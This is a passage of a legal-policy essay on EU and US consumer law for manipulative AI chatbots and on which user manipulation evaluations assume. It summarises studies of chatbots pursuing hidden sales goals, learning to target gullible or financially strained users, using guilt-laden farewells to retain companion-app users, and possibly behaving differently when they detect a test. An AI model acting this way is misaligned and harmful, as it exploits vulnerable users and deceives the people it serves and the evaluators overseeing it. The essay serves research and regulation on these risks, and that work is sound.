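The AI Act borrows from the UCPD, so changing the definition of the average consumer in consumer law could also affect how authorities interpret the AI Act. Before the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, there were broadly three positions on whether to change it. The consumer group BEUC and the Dutch consumer and competition regulator, ACM, wanted a new definition. The Brussels think tank CERRE preferred to codify the existing case law, and the industry association DIGITALEUROPE opposed any change.

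After *Compass Banca*, a codified definition could make it explicit that reasonably circumspect people have cognitive biases. This would help courts that still imagine a perfectly rational shopper, without discarding the case law that companies rely on. A new definition could go further, for example by removing the requirement to show that a bias materially distorted behaviour in the particular case, but it would also bring years of litigation over its meaning.

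The European Commission's proposal seems to leave the average-consumer standard unchanged. The Commission says in its explanatory memorandum that the proposal carries over the substance of the UCPD, including the general clause, and maintains the level of consumer protection. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports a rewording of the vulnerability test but no new definition of the average consumer. National courts would presumably keep applying the case law, including the high threshold in *Compass Banca*.

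BEUC nevertheless supported the proposal. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, published the day before the Commission's text, it welcomed the clearer limits the proposal would introduce. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because how a court imagines the average consumer matters much less if the law bans a practice outright.

### The new vulnerability test

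Article 5(3) of the proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would no longer refer to infirmity. Vulnerability could come from disability, age, credulity, or a specific misfortune or "circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the drafters took the last phrase from the UCPD's rules on aggressive practices.

Sibony and colleagues welcome the change, which they read as recognising that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances and does not depend on fixed categories. On that reading, the change would settle Ondrejová's disagreement with the Commission over whether the current list is closed. The widow would have a good case, because her husband's death clearly counts as a misfortune.

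Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, is more critical in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objecting that "being vulnerable is no longer enough". Money worries, exhaustion, distress and loneliness can change how someone responds to commercial pressure, and companies can observe these states and adapt to them. Domínguez de Olazábal also thinks sophisticated commercial systems make the distinction between average and vulnerable consumers hard to sustain.

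Both readings are plausible, because the new wording covers more kinds of circumstance but requires them to be serious. Tiredness may affect the judgement of a user who gets a sales message at midnight, but a court may not consider that circumstance grave. It is harder to predict how a court would treat attachment to a companion chatbot, because the user's judgement may be sound on every other subject. Section 247 of the British Act would be easier to apply here, since it doesn't require the circumstances to be grave.

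Before the proposal, the technology industry had also accepted that vulnerable people deserve protection. *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), from CCIA, an association of computer and communications companies, calls for special attention to them. The remaining disagreement is largely about which circumstances make someone vulnerable and how much companies must do in response.

### Manipulative interfaces and outright bans

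Article 10 of the DFA would ban interfaces that deceive, manipulate or otherwise distort behaviour. It takes much of its wording from the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services. That law's ban on manipulative interfaces applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the UCPD or data protection law already covers. The DFA would extend the ban to every trader with an online interface, including the lender, which doesn't run a platform.

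Article 10 refers to "consumers" and not to the average consumer. A court might well assume the average consumer, since the rest of the proposal builds on the UCPD, but a regulator could argue that manipulating even a minority of users is enough to breach the article. The article does not seem to require any harm beyond the deception, manipulation or distortion, which makes it much broader than Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act.

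It is also unclear how much of a chatbot's conversation counts as an interface. A button that hides the option to cancel clearly counts, but a reply persuading the user not to cancel might not, because the company designed the system but did not write that reply. Article 10 covers operating an interface as well as designing it, which supports counting the reply. If courts disagreed, the general rules on misleading and aggressive practices would still apply to the reply.

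Some designs would be prohibited without any need to imagine how a consumer would respond. Domínguez de Olazábal counts ten deceptive design practices on a new blacklist, including fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add to the list. Sibony and colleagues support this power but want it to cover offline practices too. A blacklist is convenient for a manipulation evaluation because it turns part of the test into a search for prohibited conduct, but it will always miss techniques that nobody has thought to list.

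A breach of the DFA's specific digital rules, including Article 10, would also automatically count as an unfair practice. An authority that proved the breach would not have to show separately that the company fell short of professional diligence, which is half of the general clause's test. If it relied on Article 10's general ban, it would still have to show that the interface was likely to deceive, manipulate or distort.

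### Personalised prices, advertisements and engagement

Article 13 uses a different test for personalised prices. It would prohibit a trader from setting prices through profiling in a way that is reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The court would look at the actual person who received the price and what the trader knew about them, rather than how the average member of a group would have reacted. The test also doesn't require the consumer's decision to have changed, since a vulnerable customer who would have bought the product at any price could still be harmed by paying too much.

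Article 13 requires knowledge, so it is narrower than the general vulnerability test, under which the trader only has to be able to foresee the effect. Traders would not have to process more personal data to find out who is vulnerable. This answers some of the privacy objections to protecting vulnerable people, but a lender that doesn't look into its customers' circumstances may also escape the ban, at least until a customer tells the chatbot about their debts.

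Article 12 would similarly ban traders from targeting advertisements through profiling if they know that the consumer is a minor or if they use sensitive data, such as health data. A company could not use a diagnosis of bipolar disorder to target an advertisement at the man in the manic episode. The widow's bereavement is not health data in itself, so Article 12 might not protect her. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission had preferred in its impact assessment a wider ban on personalised advertisements that exploit vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include it.

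Domínguez de Olazábal criticises Article 17 on similar grounds. Article 17 treats autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions as features that can encourage compulsive use, but it mostly requires companies to let users turn them off. The Commission rejected turning these features off by default, partly because doing so could disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred having to opt in to these features.

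An off switch works best for someone like the average consumer, who notices the problem, finds the setting and uses it. Someone who depends on a companion chatbot may be the least likely to turn off the features that keep them talking. Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that a company could cite the switch as a defence against a manipulation claim, and wants the law to clarify that a practice can be unlawful even if users can opt out of it.

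The proposal also deals with AI agents that act on people's behalf, but its first critics have concentrated on other provisions. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether it would protect consumers well when they use such agents. A test based on how the consumer reacts may detect nothing wrong with the agent that pays $450 for an item available at $425, because the user saw no manipulative interface and the agent made the choice for them.

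### American chatbot laws

American states have mostly regulated companion chatbots by imposing specific duties, without requiring proof that a chatbot changed someone's decision. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires these chatbots to tell users that they are not human, at the start and at least every three hours during continued use, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The reminder requirement covers all users and rests on the assumption, often made under the average-consumer standard, that people who have the relevant information can look after themselves.

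California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, assumes two kinds of consumer. An operator must disclose that its companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into believing it was human, a test close to the average consumer standard. For users it knows to be minors, the operator must also take measures against sexually explicit images and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. These duties are closer to the vulnerable consumer standard, though they protect only one group and depend on what the operator knows. A lonely adult gets the general disclosure and is covered by a suicide prevention procedure, but has no special protection from emotional pressure.

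Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closer to the relationship of trust. A chatbot may not advertise a product in a conversation unless it clearly identifies the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship or business connection. The company also may not use what a user has written to decide whether to show an advertisement or which product to promote, except when advertising the chatbot itself. These rules apply whether or not the user would have resisted the advertisement. They restrict what the company can gain from a user's confidences, much as equity restricts what an adviser can gain from a client.

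The exception weakens this protection, because the company's main interest may be selling longer subscriptions to the chatbot. Suppose a user writes that they cannot cope without their nightly conversations with the chatbot, and it offers them a yearly plan. A rule against conflicts of interest should cover this offer, since the company benefits directly from the user's dependence.

North Carolina's Senate Bill 624, introduced in 2025, would go furthest. It would impose a duty of loyalty on companies that operate chatbots and prohibit designs that significantly conflict with users' best interests. It calls users "trusting parties", so it effectively presumes the trust that Buttress's son had to prove in court. That presumption suits a companion or therapy chatbot better than a search tool that people consult once.

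The bill's test would also be difficult to apply where users disagree about what is good for them. One person may talk to a companion for three hours every evening because it helps them cope with a bereavement, while another does the same instead of seeing friends. A company could not tell from the hours alone which design served their best interests. The test would be easier to apply to the lender's chatbot, because recommending an expensive loan to increase the lender's profit conflicts with the borrower's interests, whatever the borrower thinks of the advice.

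## Which user existing manipulation evaluations test

People who design manipulation evaluations rarely specify which user they want to protect, whereas laws usually name the person they protect, even if only as a "consumer" or a "trusting party". But evaluation designers still choose a user when they recruit participants, write test prompts or tell a second model what to count as manipulation.

### The participants in Google DeepMind's study

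Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 participants on crowd-working platforms, where people do short online tasks for pay. Of these, 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. The nine studies covered public policy, finance and health. About a third of the participants read the slanted cards, and the others talked to Gemini 3 Pro. Under "explicit steering", the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

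The finance task most resembles the lender's chatbot. Participants believed they were trying out a new investment platform. American participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, talked to a model that argued for one of the funds, and then divided the money again. They could then keep a $1 bonus or stake it on their new strategy. In the health task, participants compared two fictitious supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

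The model was most effective in finance, where under both sets of instructions it changed more minds and led more people to stake their bonus than the cards did. It was least effective in health. Under non-explicit steering, it was even less likely than the cards to strengthen a view that people already held. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety guardrails may have made the model less engaging on health, and that the cards, which they presented as focus-group reviews, may have been unusually persuasive.

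The rates of manipulative cues already mentioned, 30.3% with explicit steering and 8.8% without, come only from public policy, because the researchers had validated their judge model only on that subject. The extra cues did not significantly increase influence there. In finance, however, explicit steering strengthened more people's existing views, and in health it changed more people's minds. Without cue counts for finance and health, nobody can tell whether the cues caused these differences.

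Some cues may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it maligned other people or made participants doubt their environment. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting. Still, an evaluator who adds up all the cues may be counting tactics that persuade people together with tactics that make them resist.

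### Average participants and average consumers

Of the three legal standards, the average consumer standard is closest to this design, because the researchers recruited adults in general and reported the effect on all of them together. But a court decides how observant and circumspect a consumer ought to be, while the participants here were whoever signed up on a crowd-working platform. A participant who skims the conversation and switches funds counts as much as one who reads every line.

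The researchers also prohibited participants from leaving the browser window, so that they could not find out that the civic organisations in the policy task were fictitious. That was sensible for the experiment, but a circumspect consumer would look things up. The results may therefore overstate how dangerous a court would consider a model.

The control group could instead lead the evaluation to understate a chatbot's influence. Material distortion depends on what the consumer would have decided without the unfair practice, but the control group's cards were slanted too, so a chatbot that was no more persuasive than the cards could still have influenced people considerably. For the lender's chatbot, a better comparison would be the same chatbot giving the interest rate, the total cost and what the lender earns.

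Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while participants in Britain and the United States differed significantly from each other in only 5 of 14. In health and public policy, participants in India were more likely to commit to an action or give up money, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often.

This doesn't show that people in India are easier to manipulate. The comparisons combined the conditions within each country, so they show how often people changed, not how much of the change the chatbot caused. The policies also differed, with some Indian participants discussing farm subsidies, for example, and some British participants discussing high-speed rail. But the result fits the weight that recital 18 of the UCPD gives to cultural factors. It is also a reason for caution in using the study under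 EU law, because none of the three countries is in the EU.

The study provides much less evidence about vulnerable consumers. Some of the 10,101 participants were presumably in debt or recently bereaved, but the main results average them with everyone else. Akbulut and colleagues leave the exploitation of vulnerable populations to future work, along with companionship, romance and mental health. They also consider it ethically indefensible to cause participants real harm, so they had to keep the stakes small. That constraint rules out experiments such as selling a ruinous loan to someone who is behind on the rent.

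Trust is mostly missing as well. Participants had no history with the model they talked to, unlike the trusting user of the budgeting chatbot. The researchers asked participants how much they trusted AI in general, and an analyst could divide the sample by their answers. But someone who trusts AI in general may not rely on a particular chatbot for advice.

### What AI companies publish

AI companies usually publish a model card or system card with each new model, describing its abilities and the tests it has undergone. Google used this method for the card and the accompanying safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. The propensity figures and the detailed results by subject and country appeared only in the March 2026 paper. Someone who read only the card would have struggled to judge how far the result applied to another group of users.

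Akbulut and colleagues also mention Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies whose public documents refer to manipulation or related ideas. They cite a 2024 Anthropic study of how persuasive its models were, which is a broader question than manipulation, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. A company can promise not to build a manipulative model in a document like the Model Spec without deciding whose reaction would show that the promise was broken. The EU's Code of Practice also leaves this open, because signatories choose their own test population.

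### Benchmarks without participants

Recruiting thousands of people is expensive, so many evaluators score only what the model writes. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of undesirable behaviour, and collected one reply to each prompt from each of 14 models. The six kinds are favouring the developer's products, fostering friendship to keep users, dishonestly reinforcing users' beliefs, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and changing a text's meaning while rephrasing it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the method still shows how a benchmark can depend on assumptions about the user.

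In one of Kran and colleagues' test prompts, the user has had a terrible day, has nobody to talk to and "could really use a friend". This user could well count as vulnerable under section 247 of the British Act, but the scoring doesn't take their loneliness into account. The judge model was told to look for attempts to foster a sense of friendship that could lead to more usage, so a warm reply could count against the chatbot whether it comforts the user for one evening or replaces their friends for a year.

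DarkBench is closest to the UCPD's blacklist. A blacklist works well for conduct that hardly anyone would defend, such as inventing a deadline, but kindness to a lonely person is much harder to condemn without knowing its effect.

DarkBench would also miss much of what the lender's chatbot does. Kran and colleagues left out false urgency because chatbots rarely used countdowns or time-limited offers, so the midnight deadline fits none of their categories. "This loan suits you" might count as favouring the company's own product. But they tested models without the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots, which is where the lender's sales strategy would be. A good score for the underlying model would therefore be weak evidence of how the lender's chatbot behaves.

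HumaneBench, by the group Building Humane Technology, includes some clearly vulnerable people in its 800 scenarios. The news site ForkLog reports that these include a teenager who asks whether to skip meals to lose weight and a person in financial hardship who wants advice on a payday loan. The developers score each reply from 1 to −1 against eight principles. According to the technology site Built In, these include respecting users' attention, fostering healthy relationships and prioritising long-term well-being. The principles cover much more than manipulation and resemble the duty to serve users' best interests in North Carolina's bill.

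The developers also test each model with instructions to follow humane principles and with instructions to disregard them. *Can AI Be Humane?*, from Building Humane Technology, announced early results for 14 models. All of them scored above 0.5 by default, but 71% became actively harmful when instructed to disregard the principles, and only three still followed them. This part of the test helps evaluate deployers, because a lender can write its own instructions for a model that behaves well by default.

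An overall score can still hide how a model treats vulnerable users. If 40 of the 800 scenarios involved people in debt, and a model scored −1 on those and 0.8 on the rest, its average would be 0.71, above the 0.5 that the developers describe as decent.

### The judge model's instructions

When a language model judges the replies, its instructions effectively set the legal threshold. In DarkBench, Kran and colleagues told their judge models to flag a chatbot that is "even slightly untruthful" in reinforcing a user's beliefs, and one that makes its own company look better in a way that is "potentially biasing". EU consumer law tolerates slight or potential effects unless they are likely to change the average consumer's decision. These instructions would protect even a very credulous reader, although nothing suggests that Kran and colleagues meant to adopt a legal standard.

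The results also depend on which model judges the replies. Judging the same replies, GPT-4o found dark patterns in 48% on average, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 43% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 32%. For attempts to foster friendship, the figures were 77%, 73% and 49%. If a regulator had set a limit of 40%, the models as a group would have passed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge and failed with either of the others.

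Kran and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the judge models agreed with three human annotators. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Overall kappa was between 0.70 and 0.75, which is fairly good, but it was only 0.44 to 0.49 for brand bias, the category closest to a conflict of interest. It is apparently harder to agree on what counts as disloyal promotion than on what counts as harmful content, where kappa was at least 0.90 for all three judge models.

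An evaluator could make the standard explicit, and so open to criticism, by describing the user in the judge model's instructions. The model could, for instance, assess whether a message would probably change the decision of a reasonably careful borrower who is two months behind on the rent. But it would predict the borrower's reaction without observing it, much as a court presumes what the average consumer expects. A court must at least give reasons that a higher court can review, whereas the judge model's predictions would need checking against real borrowers.

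### Simulated users

Evaluations can have a second model play the user, as a compromise between scoring isolated replies and recruiting people. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) turns criteria from 26 benchmarks, including HumaneBench, into 809 yes-or-no measures. The researchers tested ten models in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the user. Each scenario had two matched versions, one with a user aged 13 to 17 and one with an adult. Overall, the models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of those that tested for harm.

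The matched versions bring ImpactBench closer to the vulnerable-consumer standard than the other benchmarks, because they separate a recognised vulnerable group from everyone else. When the user wrote like a teenager, the models less often supported independent reasoning and more often behaved in ways that build dependence. This is worrying, but it doesn't show how a real teenager would react.

ImpactBench did not set a stricter standard for teenagers. The judge model saw the conversation and the definition of the behaviour, which was the same for both ages, but not the description of the user. Under Article 5(3) of the UCPD, a practice can be fair to adults and unfair to children. In ImpactBench, a reply that is harmless to a forty-year-old but too persuasive for a fourteen-year-old would pass in both the adult and teenage versions, unless the definition covered it.

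The simulated users were also unusually persistent. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues instructed them to try to make the model fail and to change tactics when it resisted. Expert reviewers thought 71% of the sampled conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. Testing under pressure is a good way to find weaknesses, but it can't show how often ordinary users encounter them. Many people who are vulnerable to a sales message would never push for one, so they would see it only if the chatbot brought it up.

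The experts found 81% of the sampled conversations somewhat or very realistic, but they were judging whether the messages sounded like a person. A simulated user can write convincingly about debt without responding to a deadline as an indebted person would. Simulation may even distort measurements of propensity, which seem to need no human participants. Akbulut and colleagues found higher rates of manipulative cues in artificial conversations than in their real ones, probably because simulated participants interact with the model differently.

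Training on real conversations can improve a user simulator. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) turned multiple-choice test questions into 7,336 conversations between people and chatbots, and found that a model's score when answering alone did not predict how well people did with its help. Training a user simulator on some of these conversations made its estimates for new questions more accurate, raising the correlation by more than 20 points.

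Test questions have correct answers, however, and people readily share their attempts at them. To train a simulator of manipulated users, researchers would need records of real people being manipulated, which would be scarce and very private for people who are in manic episodes or recently bereaved. Simulated users are therefore likely to be least accurate for the groups that the vulnerable-consumer standard protects, and evaluators would do better to use them to find risky situations than to estimate efficacy.

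### A test of loyalty

The American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports has avoided having to predict consumers' reactions by starting from a duty of loyalty. Its *Consumer Finance AI Standard* (2026) sets out nine principles for AI financial products, each with criteria and evaluation procedures. Under *Principle 7*, a product must make the consumer's financial interests its primary objective, ahead of those of the company and its partners, and nobody has to show that the product changed a decision.

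The criteria require the company to keep a list of its conflicts of interest, disclose each one when it matters in the conversation, and refuse payments that would lead the product to favour a partner over equally suitable alternatives. The company must also show that it measures success by customers' financial outcomes and not by engagement or revenue. If a conflict remains, the product must default to the option that is better for the consumer.

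Two other principles let a tester check loyalty in a conversation. *Principle 4*, on honesty and manipulation, prohibits false urgency and using a person's stated emotional state or financial anxiety to increase sales pressure. *Principle 9* requires a product that helps someone obtain a loan to state whether the terms are above, at or below market rates, and to point out a cheaper equivalent if one is available within its market. "This loan suits you" contains none of Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues, but it would fail under these principles if the chatbot said nothing about the price or the lender's interest in the sale.

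The criteria also suit paired tests. *Principle 4* requires the substance of the advice to stay the same when only the user's tone, identity or apparent preferences change. *Principle 7* requires recommendations to reflect the user's stated financial situation. A tester could ask about the same loan in a calm message and a desperate one, with the same income and debts in both, and then in a third message with different debts. The advice should change only in the third. A chatbot that recommended the loan more strongly to the desperate user would fail, whether or not any real user would have signed.

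Delicia Hand, a senior director at Consumer Reports, describes the procedure in *Test AI, Against What?*. Testers download the app, open and fund an account, move small amounts of money and read what the product tells them when something goes wrong. Nobody at the company knows which accounts belong to testers. This follows Consumer Reports' practice of buying cars anonymously at full retail price. Hand notes that language models can behave differently when they detect a test. Secret testing also covers the lender's actual chatbot, with the private instructions that DarkBench cannot reach. Consumer Reports has published the procedures so that banks, laboratories and regulators can use them.

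A tester posing as an anonymous customer can't check everything the standard requires. The tester could compare loans and find that the chatbot recommended an expensive one, but would not see the commission behind the recommendation or the measure of success used in training. The company has to disclose those, and a dishonest company has an incentive to omit something. A regulator that can demand documents could apply more of the standard than Consumer Reports can alone.

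The standard differs from equity because it applies to every AI financial product, whether or not the customer trusts it. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) gives some reason to question the presumption that customers trust these products. In a survey of 4,073 American adults, fewer than one in ten completely trusted financial companies to use AI responsibly, and 42% had a negative view of its growing use in financial services. People may still follow a particular chatbot's advice while distrusting the industry. But failing the standard shows only that the product was disloyal, so a customer who wanted a court to set aside a loan for undue influence would still have to prove that they had relied on the product.

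## Evidence on who is affected and when

A tester using Consumer Reports' standard can fail a disloyal chatbot without knowing how anyone reacts to it. The average-consumer and vulnerable-consumer standards depend on people's reactions, but the choice between them matters only if some people react more strongly than others. If the lender's midnight message persuaded indebted users no more often than anyone else, a test on ordinary adults would work for both standards. An evaluator would also learn little from a separate experiment on trusting users if trust didn't make the chatbot more persuasive.

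### Targeting susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that a chatbot can learn to manipulate only a few of its users. They trained language models to earn approval, such as a thumbs up, from users simulated by other models. In one scenario, the chatbot acted as a therapist, and users told it about urges such as taking drugs. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urge. The gameable users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent.

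Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still do this when the background did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

Ordinary testing would easily miss such behaviour. A random sample of 100 of these users would have about a 13% chance of including no gameable users. Williams and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse on them than before training.

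The experiment shows what a model can learn from gameable users, but it doesn't measure how common such people are, because the researchers created the users. The main model also had only eight billion parameters, which was small even for 2024.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that newer models engaged in targeting even though the researchers had not trained them to. In one example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

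The study tested 15 models on 540 everyday decisions. For each decision, it recorded which of two options the model preferred, then gave the model a hidden instruction to promote the other. Every message in which a customer disclosed a difficulty had a matched control that stated the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. A reply counted as exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason, or as pressure, to take the promoted option.

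The targeting effect is the increase in the rate of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers minus the increase for the controls. Suppose the hidden goal raised the rate from 2% to 25% for customers short of money, and from 1% to 14% for the controls. The targeting effect would be (25 − 2) − (14 − 1), or 10 percentage points. Subtracting the controls' increase removes the part unrelated to vulnerability.

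Across the nine open models, the effect was 10.4 points for financial strain and 6.7 points for emotional distress. Having nobody to talk to made no difference. Models exploited customers who said they knew a lot about the subject more often than those who said they knew little, perhaps because expertise is easy to flatter. Evaluators therefore can't assume that every recognised vulnerability makes manipulation more likely.

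The models also differed greatly. Gemini 3.6 Flash had targeting effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for financial strain. GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers who were short of money less often than it exploited their controls, and in one case advised such a customer not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell. GPT-6.1 Sol hardly ever promoted the hidden goal to anyone. A subgroup test would make Gemini look worse than an overall average does, and would make GPT-5.4-mini look better on financial strain.

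When the open models were also instructed to hide the goal and sound like a neutral adviser, they stopped targeting distress. They still targeted financial strain almost as much as before, which is the more worrying result for a lender's chatbot.

All of this is evidence of propensity. Jiang and colleagues examined single replies to invented customers, so they can't say whether a real customer would have taken the voucher. Even the propensity figures may be less reliable for vulnerable people. The software the researchers trained to detect exploitation missed 15% to 29% of the open models' exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, but only 8% to 16% of those to the controls. The researchers suggest that sympathetic and exploitative sentences often share most of their words.

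### The same advice for different people

Vulnerable people may also fare worse than others with advice that doesn't target them. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile of the user and once with one. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote the profiles and graded them by vulnerability.

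When the judge model had no profile of the user, it scored the answers about 5, which means "safe" on the scale. It scored the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", when the profile described a highly vulnerable user, and 5 or 6 when it described a user with low vulnerability. Kempermann and colleagues conclude that a judge model without a profile implicitly assumes an average user.

They then added up to five facts about the user to the question, so that the chatbot could adapt its answer. This raised the score for highly vulnerable users to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave without a profile. The results were similar whether the facts were those that professionals considered most relevant or those that users said they would be most likely to mention, mainly because the two lists were nearly the same.

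Nobody checked the judge model's ratings against those of human experts. The model may have lowered some scores simply because a profile listed many debts and illnesses. The direction of the result is still plausible, because advice to invest $500 a month in shares may be sensible for someone with savings but reckless for someone behind on the rent.

However, the finding is about harm, and the same influence can harm some people more than others. The suggestion about shares, for example, might persuade both users equally often but harm one of them more. This difference in harm matters more under the AI Act, which requires significant harm, than under the UCPD, which focuses on the consumer's decision.

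### Vulnerability and trust in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real users, covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, used Claude models to classify the conversations so they did not have to read them. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their own values.

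This category is broader than manipulation because it includes people who ask the chatbot to write every message they send to a partner, even if the chatbot never tries to influence them. The most common severe form, found in 0.076% of conversations, was a risk of distorted beliefs, for example when the chatbot confirmed a user's delusion that the government was persecuting them. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. At 100 million conversations a day, there would be about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs and about 300,000 with signs of severe vulnerability.

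Disempowerment potential generally rose with the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot had drafted. These signs were most strongly associated with attachment to the chatbot and deference to its authority. Both are closer to a relationship of trust than to the characteristics listed in Article 5(3) of the UCPD.

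The associations don't show that vulnerability or trust made people easier to influence. People in a crisis bring harder questions, such as what to do about a failing marriage, and these give a chatbot more opportunity to go wrong. A model also judged both the user's state and the chatbot's conduct from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could push both ratings up. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't follow how anyone's trust developed.

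Their data on user ratings do support one assumption behind Williams and colleagues' experiment. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, even where users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. A company that trained a chatbot directly on such ratings could therefore reward it for misleading people. The incentive may be weaker in practice, since a model Anthropic had trained to score responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

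### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps provide a more direct test of whether emotional appeals work better as a relationship develops. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user on six apps, exchange four messages and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative attempts to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies appealed to guilt about leaving, and others hinted at something interesting still to come. The sixth app, the wellness service Flourish, produced no such replies, so companion apps don't have to use these tactics.

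The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. After a neutral reply, participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. All five manipulative tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did. Curiosity and anger helped explain the additional messages, but enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving.

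The participants were adults from an online panel who had no prior attachment to the companion. The average-consumer standard could therefore cover these tactics if continuing to use a service counts as a transactional decision, as the proposed Digital Fairness Act would provide. A court might still doubt that an extra minute matters.

In a further experiment, 1,160 adults spent either 5 or 15 minutes with the companion before the farewell. The hint about one more thing worked equally well in both groups. This is only weak evidence against the idea that influence grows with familiarity, because ten more minutes with a new chatbot is far less than the year that the trusting user spent with the lender's chatbot.

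Tactics that use guilt may depend more on a long relationship than those that use curiosity. In the 15-minute chats, the plea "I exist solely for you" had the smallest effect of the five tactics, and feelings of guilt didn't explain any of the increase in engagement. By contrast, *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* cites Replika users who described guilt and shame about abandoning a companion by deleting or neglecting their account. These are individual reports, but they suggest that a test on new users could rank the tactics wrongly for people who have become attached.

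Attached users may also encounter the tactics more often, since the app uses them when someone says goodbye. In chat records from Flourish, the older chatbot Cleverbot and an earlier study of loneliness, De Freitas and colleagues found that people were more likely to say goodbye the more messages they had sent, and more than half did so in some of the longest conversations.

In a final experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the farewells and rated the company behind it. The farewell that hinted at one more thing, which had kept people longest, made readers no more likely to want to quit the app or criticise it to others than a neutral farewell did, although they recognised it as more manipulative. A regulator who relied on complaints would probably hear more about clingy farewells than about the most effective tactic.

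None of these experiments followed people for long enough to show whether relying on a chatbot makes them easier to influence.

### Hidden motives and ordinary people

The evidence so far gives some support for testing particular groups, but a chatbot can also mislead people with no obvious vulnerability. For *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 233 adults and excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental illness. Participants considered three invented situations, either purchases such as a fitness tracker or emotional problems such as a quarrel with a friend. They rated four options, one good and three harmful, before and after a conversation with GPT-4o.

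Some participants talked to a helpful chatbot, and others to one with a secret goal of promoting one of the harmful options. In the purchasing task, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the secret-goal chatbot and 28.3% with the helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) In the emotional task, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. A third chatbot, which had both a secret goal and a list of established psychological tactics, was no more effective at this than the one with only a secret goal.

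Most participants still found the manipulative chatbots helpful. In the purchasing task, 13.2% of those who talked to the chatbot with only a secret goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of those who talked to the version with the list of tactics. Under an average-consumer test, these results would be hard to dismiss as the reactions of a few credulous people.

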